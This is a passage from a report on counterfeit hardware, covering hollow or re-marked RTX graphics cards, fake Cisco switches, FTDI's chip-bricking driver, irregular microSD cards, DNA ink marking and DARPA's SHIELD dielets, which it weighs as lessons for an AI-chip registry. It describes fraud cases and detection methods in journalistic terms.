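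Zuhair, in *Scammers Selling GPU & Memory-Less Graphics Cards In China*, reported that a buyer in Hong Kong paid about HK$13,000 ($1,660) for an RTX 4090 without a processor. Khan, in *User Gets Scammed By Buying A “Cheap” RTX 5090 For $2,000*, described a Zotac card that had looked mostly intact, apart from one stripped screw, but that Northwestrepair found empty. Tom's Hardware's *German scammer dupes two different buyers into spending thousands* reported that a buyer in Germany paid €1,800 for a hollow Palit RTX 5090 when new ones started at €4,999. The same seller reportedly deceived a second buyer.

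A low price is a useful warning, but some cards with missing parts sell for about as much as working ones. In September 2026 a buyer paid $4,193 for a used Asus RTX 5090 from a third-party seller on Amazon, and it arrived without a processor or circuit board, according to TweakTown's *Redditor buys RTX 5090 for around $4,000 from Amazon, only to find* (2026). A working used one had sold for $4,000 in March.

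Tom's Hardware's *Seller gets scammed as eBay customer returns $4,000 RTX 5090* describes the return of a Zotac card, based on the seller's own account. The seller had tested the card before the sale, looked it over when it came back and assumed that everything was normal. The seller found that the processor and memory were missing only after the cooler came off.

Retailers can fall for the same trick and resell the card to another customer. In 2024 Northwestrepair received an Asus "RTX 4090" from a pallet of Amazon returns. The card had a 4090's cooler, but its board came from an RTX 4080, a cheaper model, and its processor looked burnt. A fake tamper seal covered one of the screws. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon sold a fake RTX 4090 FrankenGPU cobbled together* suggests that someone may have returned this assembly and kept a working 4090, but this is not certain. Nasir (2026), in *Unlucky PC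 builder sent RTX 5070 from Amazon, gets DVD rewriter*, attributes a much cruder substitution, a box of electronic junk, to a return scam.

At least one of these reports is doubtful. In August 2025 a Reddit user claimed that Amazon's French site had itself sold and shipped a new MSI RTX 5090 with no processor or memory. Khan (2025), in *User Receives MSI RTX 5090 With GPU And VRAM Chips Torn Off*, first reported this as another case of fakes in Amazon's supply, then added a correction. The price was too low for a new card, and a thermal pad visible in one photograph was missing from another. The card may have been used, or may have come from a different seller.

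A complete card, however, can fail a warranty check if its label is unreadable. *Nvidia reportedly denies RTX 5090 warranty over faded serial number* (Liu, 2026) described customers' complaints that the company had refused warranty claims because it could not read the number on the bracket. A board with no processor but a legible label would have passed that first check.

### Older processors with newer names

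A missing processor is obvious to anyone who removes the cooler, so some forgers fill the empty space with another processor. On these gaming cards the die is exposed on top of its package, and the marking is on the back of the silicon. A forger sands off this marking and engraves a new one with a laser. The marking for an RTX 4090 begins with AD102, the name of its die. Forgers usually substitute GA102, the die in the RTX 3090 and the better versions of the RTX 3080.

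The GA102 and AD102 dies are hard to tell apart by size. They measure 628 and 608 square millimetres respectively, a difference of about 3%, according to TweakTown's *There's a new GeForce RTX 4090 scam*. That article covers a 2024 case in which Northwestrepair opened an Asus card with protective film still on its cooler. The processor was marked as a 4090's, but at least one of the memory chips held 256 megabytes instead of two gigabytes. Tom's Hardware's *Scam Nvidia RTX 4090 uses a relabeled RTX 3080 Ti GPU* adds that the solder was a different kind, and that the position of a small component beside the die revealed that the processor was not a real 4090 part.

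The layout around the die has been the most useful sign in later cases too. The die sits on a laminate base, the substrate, which also carries a QR code and rows of tiny capacitors that aren't changed by sanding the die. In June 2025 a Chinese repairer received four faulty RTX 4090s from a customer who had paid an overseas seller 10,000 yuan (about $1,390) for each. Three were fakes with re-engraved processors from the previous generation. Tom's Hardware's *Customer sends four RTX 4090s to a repair technician* explains that the QR code is in the very bottom left corner of the substrate on a real 4090 and slightly higher on the older chips. Two of the fakes had it in the older position.

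The third fake had the QR code and the capacitors in the right places, but its substrate was the wrong shade of green and its metal frame did not sit properly, which exposed it. Thubron, in *Repair technician finds three of four RTX 4090s were fakes*, took these details partly from a post by UNIKO's Hardware, a site that follows the Chinese market. The forger may have known what repairers look for, since this card got the two usual signs right and failed on cruder ones. The fourth card was genuine and worked again after the repairer replaced two memory chips and some capacitors.

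Thubron mentions a Chinese gamer who paid 3,800 yuan (about $530) for a "4090" with a GA102 inside. UNIKO's Hardware describes an RTX 4080 Super that had the correct engraved marking for that model, but its capacitors matched the laptop version of the RTX 3060, a much weaker processor.

An unusually careful forgery reached the repair shop Northwestrepair in April 2026. A customer had bought an Asus RTX 4090 on eBay that would not show a picture. The part numbers and logos on the processor and memory looked right, the board was clean, and the processor was surrounded by the expected sealing compound, though it was slightly dark. According to Tom's Hardware's *RTX 4090 sent for repair is a sophisticated fake with laser-etched VRAM*, the first real clue was a solder pad that looked different from its neighbours under the microscope. Tony, the technician, then noticed faint streaks, perhaps from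 ultrasonic washing, and saw that someone had sanded the memory chips. The capacitors around the processor matched those of the RTX 3000 series.

Tony thought that only a graphics card factory could have done such neat work, and heise's *Almost perfect forgery* also calls the effort unusually high. A Tom's Hardware reader countered that a hot-air soldering station, an ultrasonic cleaner and some fake chips would be enough. The reader has a point, because the hard part of mounting a processor is making its connections work, and the fake chips didn't need working connections.

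The eBay seller said the card came from a pallet of Amazon returns. heise doubts this, since dealers who buy returns in bulk usually take out the valuable items first, and a good RTX 4090 was still worth about €2,000.

It is unclear whether a forger could make such a card run. Tom's Hardware and TweakTown both wrote in 2024 that the two processors have compatible connections, and a reader of Tom's Hardware said that workshops routinely put 4090 processors on boards made for the 3090. heise says that the older processor is wired differently and could not have worked on the Asus board, and UNIKO's Hardware says the same of RTX 30 processors on RTX 40 boards in general. Every card that repairers have described was dead, which is consistent with either view. heise said in 2025 that it was not known whether working examples were in circulation.

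### Plastic dies

A non-working substitute need not be a chip. In June 2026 a Chinese repairer known as Brother Zhang, apparently the same person who had examined the four cards a year earlier, bought a broken Asus RTX 4090 for 1,500 yuan ($222). Its processor had markings imitating those of a real AD102. Once the thermal paste was off, the surface felt wrong. The die was a piece of plastic, and the memory chips were scrap.

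Nasir reports in *Repair channel buys ASUS RTX 4090 for $222 and finds plastic die* that the fake chip's markings did not follow NVIDIA's naming scheme and that its date code gave 2030 as the year of manufacture. The QR code was missing, and the capacitors were in the wrong places. Someone who knew the genuine layout could have spotted the fake from a good photograph, but thermal paste and a cooler hid these errors until the buyer had paid.

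In a Russian case from October 2026, a buyer paid 30,000 roubles (about $350) for an RTX 4090 board without a cooler as a repair project. The repair specialist VIK-off found a dummy processor and dummy memory on it. Tom's Hardware's *Buyer pays $350 for broken RTX 4090 project* reports that the forgers had copied intricate details, including the labelling. The buyer could see the fake die before paying, so it had to look better than one hidden by a cooler. The missing cooler also gave the seller an excuse, since it was difficult to check whether the card worked without one.

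### Why so many fakes are sold as broken

The simplest test of a graphics card is to plug it in. A stripped board and a plastic die both fail this test immediately, so a seller has to keep the buyer from trying the card or explain the failure in advance, and can do both by calling the card broken.

The description attracts no suspicion because there is an honest trade in broken cards, which repairers buy in the hope of fixing and reselling them. Mein-MMO's *A dealer is currently selling RTX 5090 graphics cards* reports that LDLC, a French retailer founded in 1996, openly offered defective RTX 5090s from €1,499. A price of $222 would alarm a gamer but can look reasonable to a repairer. A working card would be worth more than $1,500, so a repairer who could fix one in six would make a profit before the cost of parts and labour.

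It also makes the fraud harder to prove. The buyer of a broken card expects a short circuit or a blank screen, so may spend hours on repairs before suspecting the processor. In the April 2026 case, Tony measured numerous short circuits, which heise says often indicate that someone has removed the processor and memory. But the chips appeared to be there, so that explanation looked wrong.

An inspector counting AI chips would face the same excuse. Some accelerators in any large data centre will be broken, and an operator could claim that a stand-in is one of them. If the inspector tested only the cards the operator said were working, the stand-ins would never undergo the test that exposes them most easily.

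### Working cards that report a false model

Other fakes do start up. Sellers have altered the firmware of old, working cards so that they report a newer model's device ID, the number a computer uses to identify the card. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA GeForce GTX 1050 Ti Fake Card*, an entry in a database of graphics cards, describes one such product, which contains the chip from a much older GTS 450. Several designs of the fake are in circulation.

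In 2014, the German wholesaler Kosatec sold cards that showed up in software as the GeForce GTX 660 but were really the older GT 440. In heise's testing, they scored less than a quarter of a real GTX 660's result on a standard benchmark. Kosatec said it had bought them in good faith from the card brand Point of View, which found no match for their serial numbers in its database and denied any connection. But bit-tech's *Fake Nvidia GTX 660 boards appear in Germany* (2014) later added a statement from Point of View's managing director, who said the company was investigating internally and at the Chinese factory that had produced the cards. The missing serial numbers showed that something was wrong with the cards, but not who had made them.

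In 2018 the German magazine c't bought eight suspiciously cheap "GTX 1060" cards on eBay, and all eight were fakes containing the GTS 450's chip. DV Hardware reports asking prices of €54–80, when a genuine second-hand card usually cost at least €150. PCGamesN (2018) mentions two visible clues, an obsolete VGA monitor socket and a connector for linking two cards, which the GTX 1060 never had. The sellers denied the forgery, and refunds took a long time. This is the only case here in which someone deliberately bought several cards to test them, so it gives a rate of fakes, but only among offers that already looked too cheap.

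Gamers Nexus' *Fake "GTX 1050 1GB" Scam GPU Benchmark & Review*, also from 2018, describes a card that the reviewers bought for $80. GPU-Z, a free identification program, recognised it as a GTX 1050, but it had the chip of a GTX 650 Ti from 2012. The forger seemed to have changed only the reported name. The card averaged 21 frames a second in the game *Ghost Recon: Wildlands*, against 47 for a real GTX 1050.

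GPU-Z's developers then added a check for such cards. Mott, in *GPU-Z Can Now Sniff Out Fake Nvidia Graphics Cards*, reports that the program began to put "[FAKE]" in front of the name. Version 2.12.0 could detect 14 old NVIDIA chips under false names, according to TechPowerUp's release notes. The check compares the device ID with the chip that is actually present, as GPU-Z's developer explained in the forum thread *Why does the GPU-Z show that my graphics card is fake?* after a user's three NVS 300 office cards had triggered the warning. Their device ID belonged to a GT218 chip with 16 cores, but GPU-Z detected a GT216 with 24.

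Those cards were genuine. The author concluded that NVIDIA itself had used a different chip for some of them, and promised to remove the warning. Such a check needs an accurate list of the combinations the manufacturer sold, which an outsider has to work out from reports like this one.

A participant in the same thread thought NVIDIA had since stopped people from loading false firmware onto newer cards. heise was less confident, pointing out that RTX 4090s with twice the normal memory were circulating in China. It took this as a sign that altering the firmware was not much of an obstacle there.

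### What a card proves by running

Firmware can change the name a card reports but not its speed. Running a demanding workload is therefore a stronger test than reading the name, and it requires only a result from a real card for comparison, not a list of genuine combinations. The table shows how each kind of substitute would fare on a computer that the buyer controls.

| What the buyer received | Switching it on | Reading the model name | Running a demanding workload |
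|---|---|---|---|
| Stripped board | Fails | No name to read | Cannot run |
| Plastic die or dead re-marked chip | Fails | No name to read | Cannot run |
| Older card with altered firmware | Passes | Passes, unless the software also checks the chip | Far too slow |
| Used card sold as new | Passes | Passes | Passes, unless the card is worn out |
| Another working card of the same model | Passes | Passes | Passes |

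The older cards were easy to catch because the gap in speed was large. Detecting a substitution between cards with similar performance would take more careful measurement. NVIDIA's RTX 4090D, a version for the Chinese market, was expected to be only about 5% slower in games than the RTX 4090, and differences in cooling or settings could hide a gap of that size.

A used card of the right model may show no gap. Law (2023), in *Chinese Authorities Raid Counterfeit GPU Operation*, reported 22 arrests in China over second-hand cards sold as brand new. PC Gamer's *Million dollar GPU counterfeiting ring busted by Chinese police* describes what may be the same case, in which the sellers cleaned and repackaged the cards. Arrests and police allegations prove less than a conviction, but they don't depend on a repairer's video.

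The last row of the table matters most to a registry. A good result shows that a capable card did the work, but not that it was the registered card. If the operator's server can pass the job over a network to another machine, the work may not even have happened in that rack.

### Few documented fakes of data-centre accelerators

There seems to be no well-documented public case of a counterfeit A100, H100 or later NVIDIA data-centre processor sold to a customer. The nearest is a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *GPU authenticity*, started by someone who had bought "a couple of" second-hand H100 cards of the type that plugs into an ordinary expansion slot. The cards reported the device ID 0x2330, which belongs to the SXM5 version, a module for specialised server boards. The documentation gave 0x2331 for the slot version. Each card also had a warranty sticker over a screw, which the buyer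 had not seen in pictures of factory-sealed cards. The cards otherwise looked fine, and nobody in the thread established whether they were counterfeit, refurbished or just unusual.

The reply recommended attestation, in which the graphics processor uses its built-in key to prove that NVIDIA made it. This requires a compatible Intel or AMD CPU and special software. Attestation would confirm that the chip was a real H100, rather than a plastic die or an older chip. But the reply warned that an H100 chip moved from an SXM5 module to a slot card would also pass, if someone got the combination to work. Workshops already perform this kind of transplant on gaming cards.

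Chinese repair firms have the skills to work on these chips. Notebookcheck describes a trade in repairing A100s and H100s, many of which have run at full load for years. One graphics card specialist created a subsidiary for AI processors in late 2024 and refurbishes them by the hundred. There is no evidence that these firms pass off used chips as new.

The lack of cases could mean that there are few fakes. Companies buy most accelerators, often inside complete servers, and put them to work soon after delivery, which would expose a dead or much slower chip. Victims could also be keeping quiet. A firm that bought restricted chips on the grey market has good reasons not to publicise a fake, unlike a gamer who receives an empty RTX 5090. The dummy AI servers that prosecutors have described would not appear in buyers' reports, since they were meant to satisfy an inspector and nobody had to buy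 them.

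## Electronic serial numbers and security marks: how they fared against counterfeiters

Ink and stickers are easy to forge, so manufacturers and the US military have tried identifiers meant to be harder to copy. Some products store a serial number electronically, and some test their own hardware every time they start. The military has also put plant DNA in ink and funded the development of an authentication chip smaller than a grain of sand.

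Electronic serial numbers and security marks can fail in three ways. A forger can copy an identifier, for instance by printing a real serial number on a second device. A forger can also bypass the check that is supposed to read the identifier. Or the check may work, but nobody runs it. Each failure needs its own remedy. A stronger cryptographic key, for example, does not protect a buyer who never authenticates the chip.

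### Serial numbers taken from real switches

Onur Aksoy of Miami sold counterfeit Cisco network equipment. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *CEO of Dozens of Companies Sentenced to 78 Months in Prison* (2024), his business had at least 19 companies, about 15 shops on Amazon and at least 10 on eBay. His suppliers in China and Hong Kong altered older, cheaper Cisco devices, some of them discarded, to look like newer, more expensive models. They often installed pirated Cisco software, along with components that bypassed the software's checks on the licence and the hardware. Forged labels, boxes and papers made the devices look new.

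The business took in more than $100 million. Hospitals, schools and government agencies bought its devices, and a review by the government and private companies found many of them in military systems, some of which were classified. The military systems included support systems for the F-15, F-18 and F-22 fighters, the Apache helicopter and the B-52 bomber, and flight simulators for the P-8, the patrol aircraft that had also received re-marked chips in its ice detector. The IPR Center, a US government body that coordinates investigations of counterfeiting, lists the FBI among the customers.

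In June 2023 Aksoy pleaded guilty to conspiracy and to one count of mail fraud over a single switch shipped to New Jersey in December 2019. A judge sentenced Aksoy to 78 months in prison in May 2024, and Aksoy agreed to pay Cisco $100 million. The details about serial numbers are allegations from the indictment, the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Onur Aksoy*. Aksoy did not necessarily admit all of them by pleading guilty to the conspiracy.

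According to the indictment, the suppliers often used serial numbers that Cisco had already given to genuine products. They printed the numbers on forged labels and stuck the labels where Cisco puts its own, inside and outside the device. Checking only whether Cisco issued a number does not expose these fakes, but someone can detect them by noticing that two devices share a number or that the number belongs to a different model.

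In August 2019 one of Aksoy's employees sent colleagues a photograph of two boxes with identical serial numbers and called the duplication a "big problem". Someone in the chat suggested flagging duplicates in the company's system. Staff also noted in the company's inventory lists that Cisco's system showed some serial numbers as belonging to a different product and one as stolen.

The indictment alleges that Aksoy's staff also screened serial numbers against Cisco's records. Each Smart Net support contract from Cisco covers one serial number, and an online tool shows whether a number already has a contract. A customer who tried to buy support for a number that was already covered would learn that something was wrong. The tool can help honest buyers spot such numbers, but the staff allegedly used it to avoid them, through an account in the name of a person and a company supposedly in Bolivia.

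The screening was imperfect, and some customers complained after they had paid that their devices did not qualify for support. Still, the seller seems to have checked Cisco's records more systematically than the buyers did. The price, as much as 88% below Cisco's, should also have warned buyers.

Finding fakes did little to stop the trade. From 2014 to 2022, US customs officers seized about 180 shipments to Aksoy's companies, containing about 860 devices. The Amazon shops alone sold about 61,310, so customs caught roughly 14 devices for every 1,000 sold there. The suppliers split large orders into small parcels and sent them on different days. Cisco sent seven letters telling Aksoy to stop, and Aksoy had a lawyer answer at least two of them with forged documents. A federal investigation began in 2016, according to the IPR Center, but agents did not search the warehouse until July 2021, when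 they found 1,156 more counterfeits.

A registry of AI chips could automatically search for duplicate serial numbers. This would catch a careless forger only if both devices were registered, so it would miss a card that an operator had secretly sold to an undeclared site.

### Two switches that passed their own test

As a further defence, the software on Cisco's switches checks whether it is running on Cisco hardware. In autumn 2019 an IT company upgraded the software on some of its switches, and they stopped working. While arranging replacements, the company learned that the switches were probably counterfeit and asked the security firm F-Secure to find out whether anyone had used them to spy on its network.

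*The Fake Cisco* (Janushkevich, 2020) examines two counterfeit switches, both sold as the 48-port Catalyst 2960-X. Counterfeit A, which had an old version of the software, still worked, but Counterfeit B had received a software upgrade and no longer functioned as a switch. For comparison, Janushkevich's team bought a 2960-X from an authorised distributor and had the manufacturer confirm that it was genuine.

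On the outside, a counterfeit's port numbers were bright white instead of grey and slightly out of line, its mode button had a slightly different shape, and a small square that should have been bright yellow was greenish. Janushkevich thought these differences would be hard to notice without a real switch beside the fake.

Both counterfeits lacked the holographic sticker found inside the genuine unit. Counterfeit A had an extra component on its processor board and traces of solder flux around a memory chip, which suggested that someone had replaced the chip. Someone had used a laser to remove the markings from two chips on Counterfeit B. Some of the other differences may have arisen because the genuine switch was a later hardware version than the two fakes. The switches also displayed the serial numbers of their parts at start-up, so the team could compare them with the labels. Janushkevich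 treated a mismatch as a sign that someone had replaced a part, which can also happen in an honest repair.

The authenticity check was supposed to show whether a switch was genuine without the need for a microscope. When a Cisco 2960-X switch starts, each piece of software verifies the digital signature of the next before running it, which should prevent anyone from running altered software. The main software, which starts last, then checks the hardware and shuts down the switch's normal functions if the hardware fails. This is meant to stop people from running Cisco's software on unauthorised equipment.

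Both counterfeits passed these checks every time they started, because the forgers had altered the hardware and the start-up software to make the checks report success. They did not need to copy Cisco's secret signing key. One of the fakes exploited a previously unknown weakness in a security component that the genuine switch also had. The check did work on unaltered hardware. When the team moved a memory chip with the forgers' software into the genuine switch, the switch would not start.

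Counterfeit B took far more work than Counterfeit A, which seemed to be a Cisco board with a cheap addition. For Counterfeit B, the forgers had changed the design of the board itself. Janushkevich concluded that they had either obtained Cisco's design files or reconstructed the board from genuine ones, and that either way they had spent heavily on design, manufacture and testing. A commercial counterfeiter apparently considered this worthwhile for an ordinary office switch. An AI accelerator sells for far more, so it could justify at least as much effort.

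F-Secure found no backdoor, and the changes it could read served only to get past the licence and authenticity checks. It stated this with "a reasonable level of confidence". The finding is stronger for Counterfeit A, because the team could not analyse some of the code in Counterfeit B's replacement chip, which appeared to be encrypted. Even without a backdoor, an intruder can more easily keep control of a switch that no longer verifies its own software.

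The software update exposed the fakes because it overwrote the forgers' changes with Cisco's own start-up software. The next time the switch started, it failed the main software's hardware check and displayed a warning that it might not have been made by Cisco. Reinstalling the old version did not get the switch working again.

A software update can be a powerful test because the forger has to prepare for software that does not exist yet. In this case the test was accidental, as the IT company simply wanted newer software. Counterfeit A had never received such an update and would presumably have kept working as long as its owner did not install one. An operator with something to hide could postpone updates indefinitely, unless an inspector insisted on one and watched it happen.

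### The driver that disabled imitation chips

FTDI, a British company, makes chips that connect a computer's USB port to equipment with an older serial connection. Every USB device reports two numbers that identify its maker and product, and the computer uses them to choose a driver. No secret protects these numbers, so another company's chip can report FTDI's numbers and work with FTDI's driver.

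Zeptobars' *FTDI FT232RL* (2014), by a group that opens and photographs chips, compared a genuine chip with a fake. The genuine chip's marking was laser-engraved, while the fake's was printed. The dies inside were completely different. The fake's was about 15% larger and carried the text "SUPEREAL". The fake was apparently a general-purpose microcontroller programmed to imitate FTDI's chip.

Zeptobars estimated that either die cost about 10–15 cents to make, so the forger saved little on silicon. It saved more by not having to launch its own chip, which would have meant buying a USB vendor ID, getting a driver signed by Microsoft, advertising, and waiting two or three years for customers to design products around the chip. A copy could go straight into existing products.

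The counterfeit chips worked until FTDI changed its driver to check for differences between their behaviour and that of genuine chips. The forgers had copied what the old driver needed, but they could not anticipate a later driver's tests without reconstructing the whole circuit. By February 2014 a new driver was recognising the fakes and sending only zeros through them. Users had little sign of the cause, because the zeros looked like any other fault.

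In October 2014 users noticed that FTDI's latest driver went further and set the fake chip's product number to zero, after which Windows, OS X and Linux no longer recognised the device. Hackaday's *FTDI Screws Up, Backs Down* (2014) traced the behaviour to two driver versions from August 26. Windows Update had been installing the driver automatically, so people could lose the use of a working product without doing anything. Many had bought the product in good faith from a company that might not have known about the fake either.

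FTDI withdrew both versions within days. The Register's *FTDI yanks chip-bricking driver from Windows Update, vows to fight on* (2014) quotes FTDI's chief executive, Fred Dart, who promised a replacement that would still reject fakes but not damage them. A Linux contributor, Perry Hung, added the zeroed number to Linux's list of supported devices so the disabled chips could work there again. By early 2016, according to Hackaday's *FTDI Drivers Break Fake Chips, Again* (2016), the Windows driver made fake chips output the words "NON GENUINE DEVICE FOUND!" Zeptobars had suggested two years earlier that FTDI do something similar. The message at least told people what was wrong, although a machine at the other end of the cable might process it as data.

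The test appears to have been good, but FTDI could not act on the result without hurting the people who had been cheated. The test also checked only the chip's behaviour, not the name on the package. Zeptobars was not sure that all compatible chips carried FTDI's logo, so the driver may have disabled some that were never sold as FTDI's.

### Memory cards with improbable serial numbers

In another case, production failures led an engineer to memory cards whose electronic identity was suspicious from the beginning. Andrew "bunnie" Huang worked for Chumby, which made small internet-connected gadgets in China. In December 2009, many units began to fail in production, and Huang found that all the failing ones had Kingston memory cards from a single lot. The lot had about a thousand cards, which cost roughly $4–5 each.

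Huang's *On MicroSD Problems* (bunniestudios, 2010) describes a set of irregular microSD cards in detail. The first odd sign was the lot code. On normal Kingston cards it was laser-engraved and changed with every tray of 96, but the irregular cards all had the same code, printed along with the logo. The "D" in their microSD logo was also broken in a way rarely seen on Kingston's cards.

Memory cards store data that a computer can read, including a serial number and a manufacturing date. The irregular card had the serial number 2,400 and no date, while a normal one had the number 2,623,720,166. Other cards in the irregular lot also had numbers in the hundreds or low thousands, and Huang thought it very unlikely that Chumby had received the first few thousand cards a factory ever made. This suggested to him a "ghost shift", in which a worker runs the factory's machines off the books at night,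 often with material meant for scrap.

But the cards had come from an authorised Kingston distributor. When Huang presented the evidence, Kingston insisted that they were authentic and exchanged them, but did not explain the serial numbers. A commenter on the blog described a similar-looking card bought from an Amazon seller, and said Kingston had called that card counterfeit after looking at photographs.

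Huang then bought about ten cards in the electronics markets of Shenzhen for 30–50 yuan each ($4.40–7.30). Many traders kept loose cards in trays. After a customer agreed to buy one, the trader put it in Kingston packaging and added a certificate with a hologram, serial numbers and a Kingston web address for checking the numbers. The security label was sold separately from the cards, so traders could use it to make any card look genuine.

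Huang dissolved the packages of several cards in acid and compared the chips. The irregular card had the same controller chip as an outright fake from the market, and both had low serial numbers. All the Kingston cards, including the irregular one, contained memory from Toshiba and SanDisk's joint factories. Outward appearance was a poor guide to quality, since one of the best-built cards, a Samsung from an official wholesaler, had no printing on it.

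Huang hesitated to call the irregular card a fake, and the evidence does not settle the question. It could have come from a ghost shift or from a careless manufacturer that Kingston had authorised. The serial number was useful because whoever made the cards had not bothered to write a plausible one. Nothing described in the case would have prevented them from doing so, since the number had no key or signature. Even so, Chumby could have flagged the lot before production by reading the numbers when the cards arrived. Huang set out to draw up rules for inspecting incoming cards only after the incident.

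### Plant DNA in the ink

The US military tried to make the printing on chips hard to copy. From November 15, 2012, the Defense Logistics Agency, which buys spare parts for the armed forces, required suppliers to mark microcircuits with plant DNA from a single company, Applied DNA Sciences of New York. The agency's *Frequently Asked Questions for DNA Marking* (2014) explains that each supplier received its own DNA mark, which it could mix into its ordinary ink or apply invisibly. To check a chip, someone swabbed it and sent the swab to a laboratory to be tested for the right DNA.

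The agency had tested the method for more than 18 months. One trial marked about 14,000 chips at an American manufacturer, and a second marked more than 350,000 at a factory abroad. An independent laboratory attacked the mark with chemicals and mechanical tools but could not defeat it. In a trial of the whole procedure, the agency authenticated every swab it received. These results suggest that the mark would be difficult to copy, although a manufacturer would usually want more than one outside laboratory to try.

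The DNA mark identified the company that applied it, not the individual chip, so it could not distinguish between two chips from the same supplier. One of the agency's approved lists was for distributors that test parts, and these distributors did not need papers tracing a chip back to its manufacturer. If one of them bought a fake that passed its tests, it would mark the fake with genuine DNA, and a laboratory would then correctly report that the DNA was authentic. A used chip that still had its original surface would presumably keep its DNA as well.

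*Pentagon stirs up semiconductor industry with its requirement to mark parts* (Keller, 2012) reported that chipmakers objected to the marking rule as soon as it took effect. They argued that it could not adequately authenticate older stock, that the agency had not tested it enough and that it would raise costs. The objection about older stock was serious because those chips were already made, and someone else had to vouch for them before they could be marked.

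The agency published no target for the cost per chip. In the 2014 document it said only that the costs were "not expected to be significant" and that it would pay for suppliers' annual licences. AERI, a distributor, put the cost of preparing to mark chips at more than $50,000 per distributor in its blog post *Distributors No Longer Responsible for DNA Marking of Electronic Components* (2014). This is one company's figure and may not be typical, but a small dealer with few military orders could not easily recover that much.

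The Defense Logistics Agency stopped asking suppliers to do the DNA marking after two years. Circuits Assembly's *US DLA to Centralize DNA Marking of Components* reports that from December 15, 2014, the agency's laboratory in Columbus, Ohio, marked all the chips in that category, partly to reduce the overall cost. After the change, chips went from the supplier to the test centre for marking, and then to a warehouse (Defense Logistics Agency, 2021).

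The DNA mark was originally supposed to show that an approved supplier had handled the chip. After this change, it showed that the chip had passed through the agency's laboratory and helped trace it to a contract. A fake that passed the laboratory's inspection would leave with a genuine mark. The mark could still expose someone who replaced a chip in the warehouse, and it could show who had sold a bad one, which might deter the seller.

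According to Military Embedded Systems, a trade magazine, the authorised suppliers called the marking a waste of taxpayers' money. They said the agency wanted marking so it could save money by buying from brokers, which increased the risk of counterfeits. The suppliers had a commercial interest in keeping brokers out. But most of the re-marked chips in the Senate cases did come through brokers, and marking a chip after delivery cannot make its source more reliable.

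Jones (2016), in *DNA marking technology improves quality through fraud prevention*, reported that the agency's laboratory had marked more than 120,000 chips and that more than 700,000 marked chips were in circulation. The larger figure may include chips from the two early trials. Neither Jones nor the agency's 2014 document reports how many counterfeits were caught, and it is unclear how often anyone swabbed a chip after it left the warehouse. If units in the field rarely swabbed chips, the DNA marks gave them little protection in practice.

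The programme later became small. A contract signed in May 2021 was worth at most $1.04 million over five years, according to Applied DNA Sciences' *U.S. Defense Logistics Agency Exercises 1-Year Option Period* (2024). That is about $208,000 a year for an agency that buys for all the armed forces. In February 2025 the company left the DNA tagging business to cut costs and concentrate on making DNA for medicines, according to its *Applied DNA Sharpens Strategic Focus on Synthetic DNA Manufacturing for Biotherapeutics Applications* (2025).

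In April 2026, the Defense Logistics Agency's *Advanced Microcircuit Traceability and Counterfeit Mitigation Solutions for DLA* (2026) invited other companies to propose new or alternative technologies at least as good as the DNA mark. It says the agency still needs a reliable way to trace a chip to its original vendor once the chip is out of its packaging. Replies were due on May 22, 2026, the latest month in which the five-year contract could end. The notice did not commit the agency to buying anything and gave no reason for the search. But relying on one small company for the ink was clearly a risk, because even a mark that nobody could copy could disappear if its only maker preferred another market.

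### An authentication chip inside the package

DNA ink had to be checked in a laboratory, and it marked only the surface of the package. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, wanted a mark inside the package that could be checked immediately. DARPA (2014) announced the programme, SHIELD, that February and asked researchers for a "dielet", a chip 100 micrometres on each side with its own encryption and sensors to detect tampering. The programme's manager, Kerry Bernstein, wanted a dielet that "costs less than a penny per unit", according to an archived copy of the announcement. The dielet also had to make counterfeiting too expensive and too difficult.

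A hand-held reader placed close to the package powers the dielet by radio, so the dielet doesn't need a battery or a connection to the chip it protects. The reader then sends a cryptographic challenge, which a dielet can answer correctly only with a secret key. The challenge is different each time, so a forger can't reuse a recorded answer. SRI International (2018), which helped develop the system, had the reader pass the exchange over the internet to a verification server. The method can test a chip that is switched off or still in a box, and the secret key never has to appear on a label or screen.

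SHIELD avoids the weakness of Aksoy's serial numbers, because reading a dielet does not reveal enough to copy it. It also leaves authentication to a remote server, whereas the check in the Cisco switch relied on the suspect equipment itself. A forger would have to extract the key, move a real dielet into another package or interfere with the reader, and the tamper sensors were supposed to guard against the first two.

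The sensors mattered most for detecting recycled chips, the most common kind of counterfeit. A used chip would have a genuine dielet, so it would pass the encryption check. Only a sensor that had recorded signs of earlier use, or a server record that someone had already installed the chip, could show that it was not new. Route Fifty's *Can DARPA secure the electronics supply chain?* (2019) quotes Serge Leef, who by then managed SHIELD, as saying that it was "really difficult" to distinguish recycled parts from new ones.

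The researchers began with dummy dielets, to learn how to cut, sort and place something the size of a dust speck. At that stage DARPA expected a finished dielet to hold up to 100,000 transistors and use less than 50 microwatts. A team led by the defence contractor Northrop Grumman then designed a version only 20 micrometres thick. It was built with a 14-nanometre process, according to the team's paper, *Supply Chain Hardware Integrity for Electronics Defense (SHIELD) Using Small “Dielets”*. SRI International put a dielet into the package of a Xilinx chip and read it with an Android device.

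In January 2019 Route Fifty still described the dielets as prototypes. Later Leef told AFCEA, a military communications association, that the programme was in its final stages. Leef put the cost of a dielet below one cent, compared with at least 25 cents for existing security chips. That would meet the target, but the figure came from the programme's manager and covered only the dielet. A working system would also need readers, a server maintained for as long as the chips were in use, and a change to the packaging process at every participating factory.

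There seems to be no public record of a chipmaker putting dielets into its ordinary products. AFCEA reported that DARPA would build on the work in another programme, AISS, which aimed to automate adding security features to chip designs. SHIELD appears to have ended with a successful demonstration but no known customers, so nobody knows how it would have fared against counterfeiters with a reason to attack it.

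The dielet would have helped only with chips made after a manufacturer adopted it. Many counterfeits are sold as obsolete parts, and no one can put a dielet into a package that left the factory decades ago. For years, buyers would have had to accept many genuine chips without one, so a forger could have avoided the cryptography by selling a re-marked chip as old stock.

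## Moved labels and dummy AI servers

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people linked to the American server maker Supermicro with diverting AI servers to China. To hide the diversion, the three allegedly filled warehouses with non-working replicas and used a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers. This is the closest public case to a substitution attack on a registry of AI chips.

The three are Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member of Supermicro; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, the general manager of its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". Sun pleaded guilty in October. Liaw denies the charges, and Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges. Except for what Sun has admitted, the details of the scheme are allegations.

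### Through Taiwan and Southeast Asia

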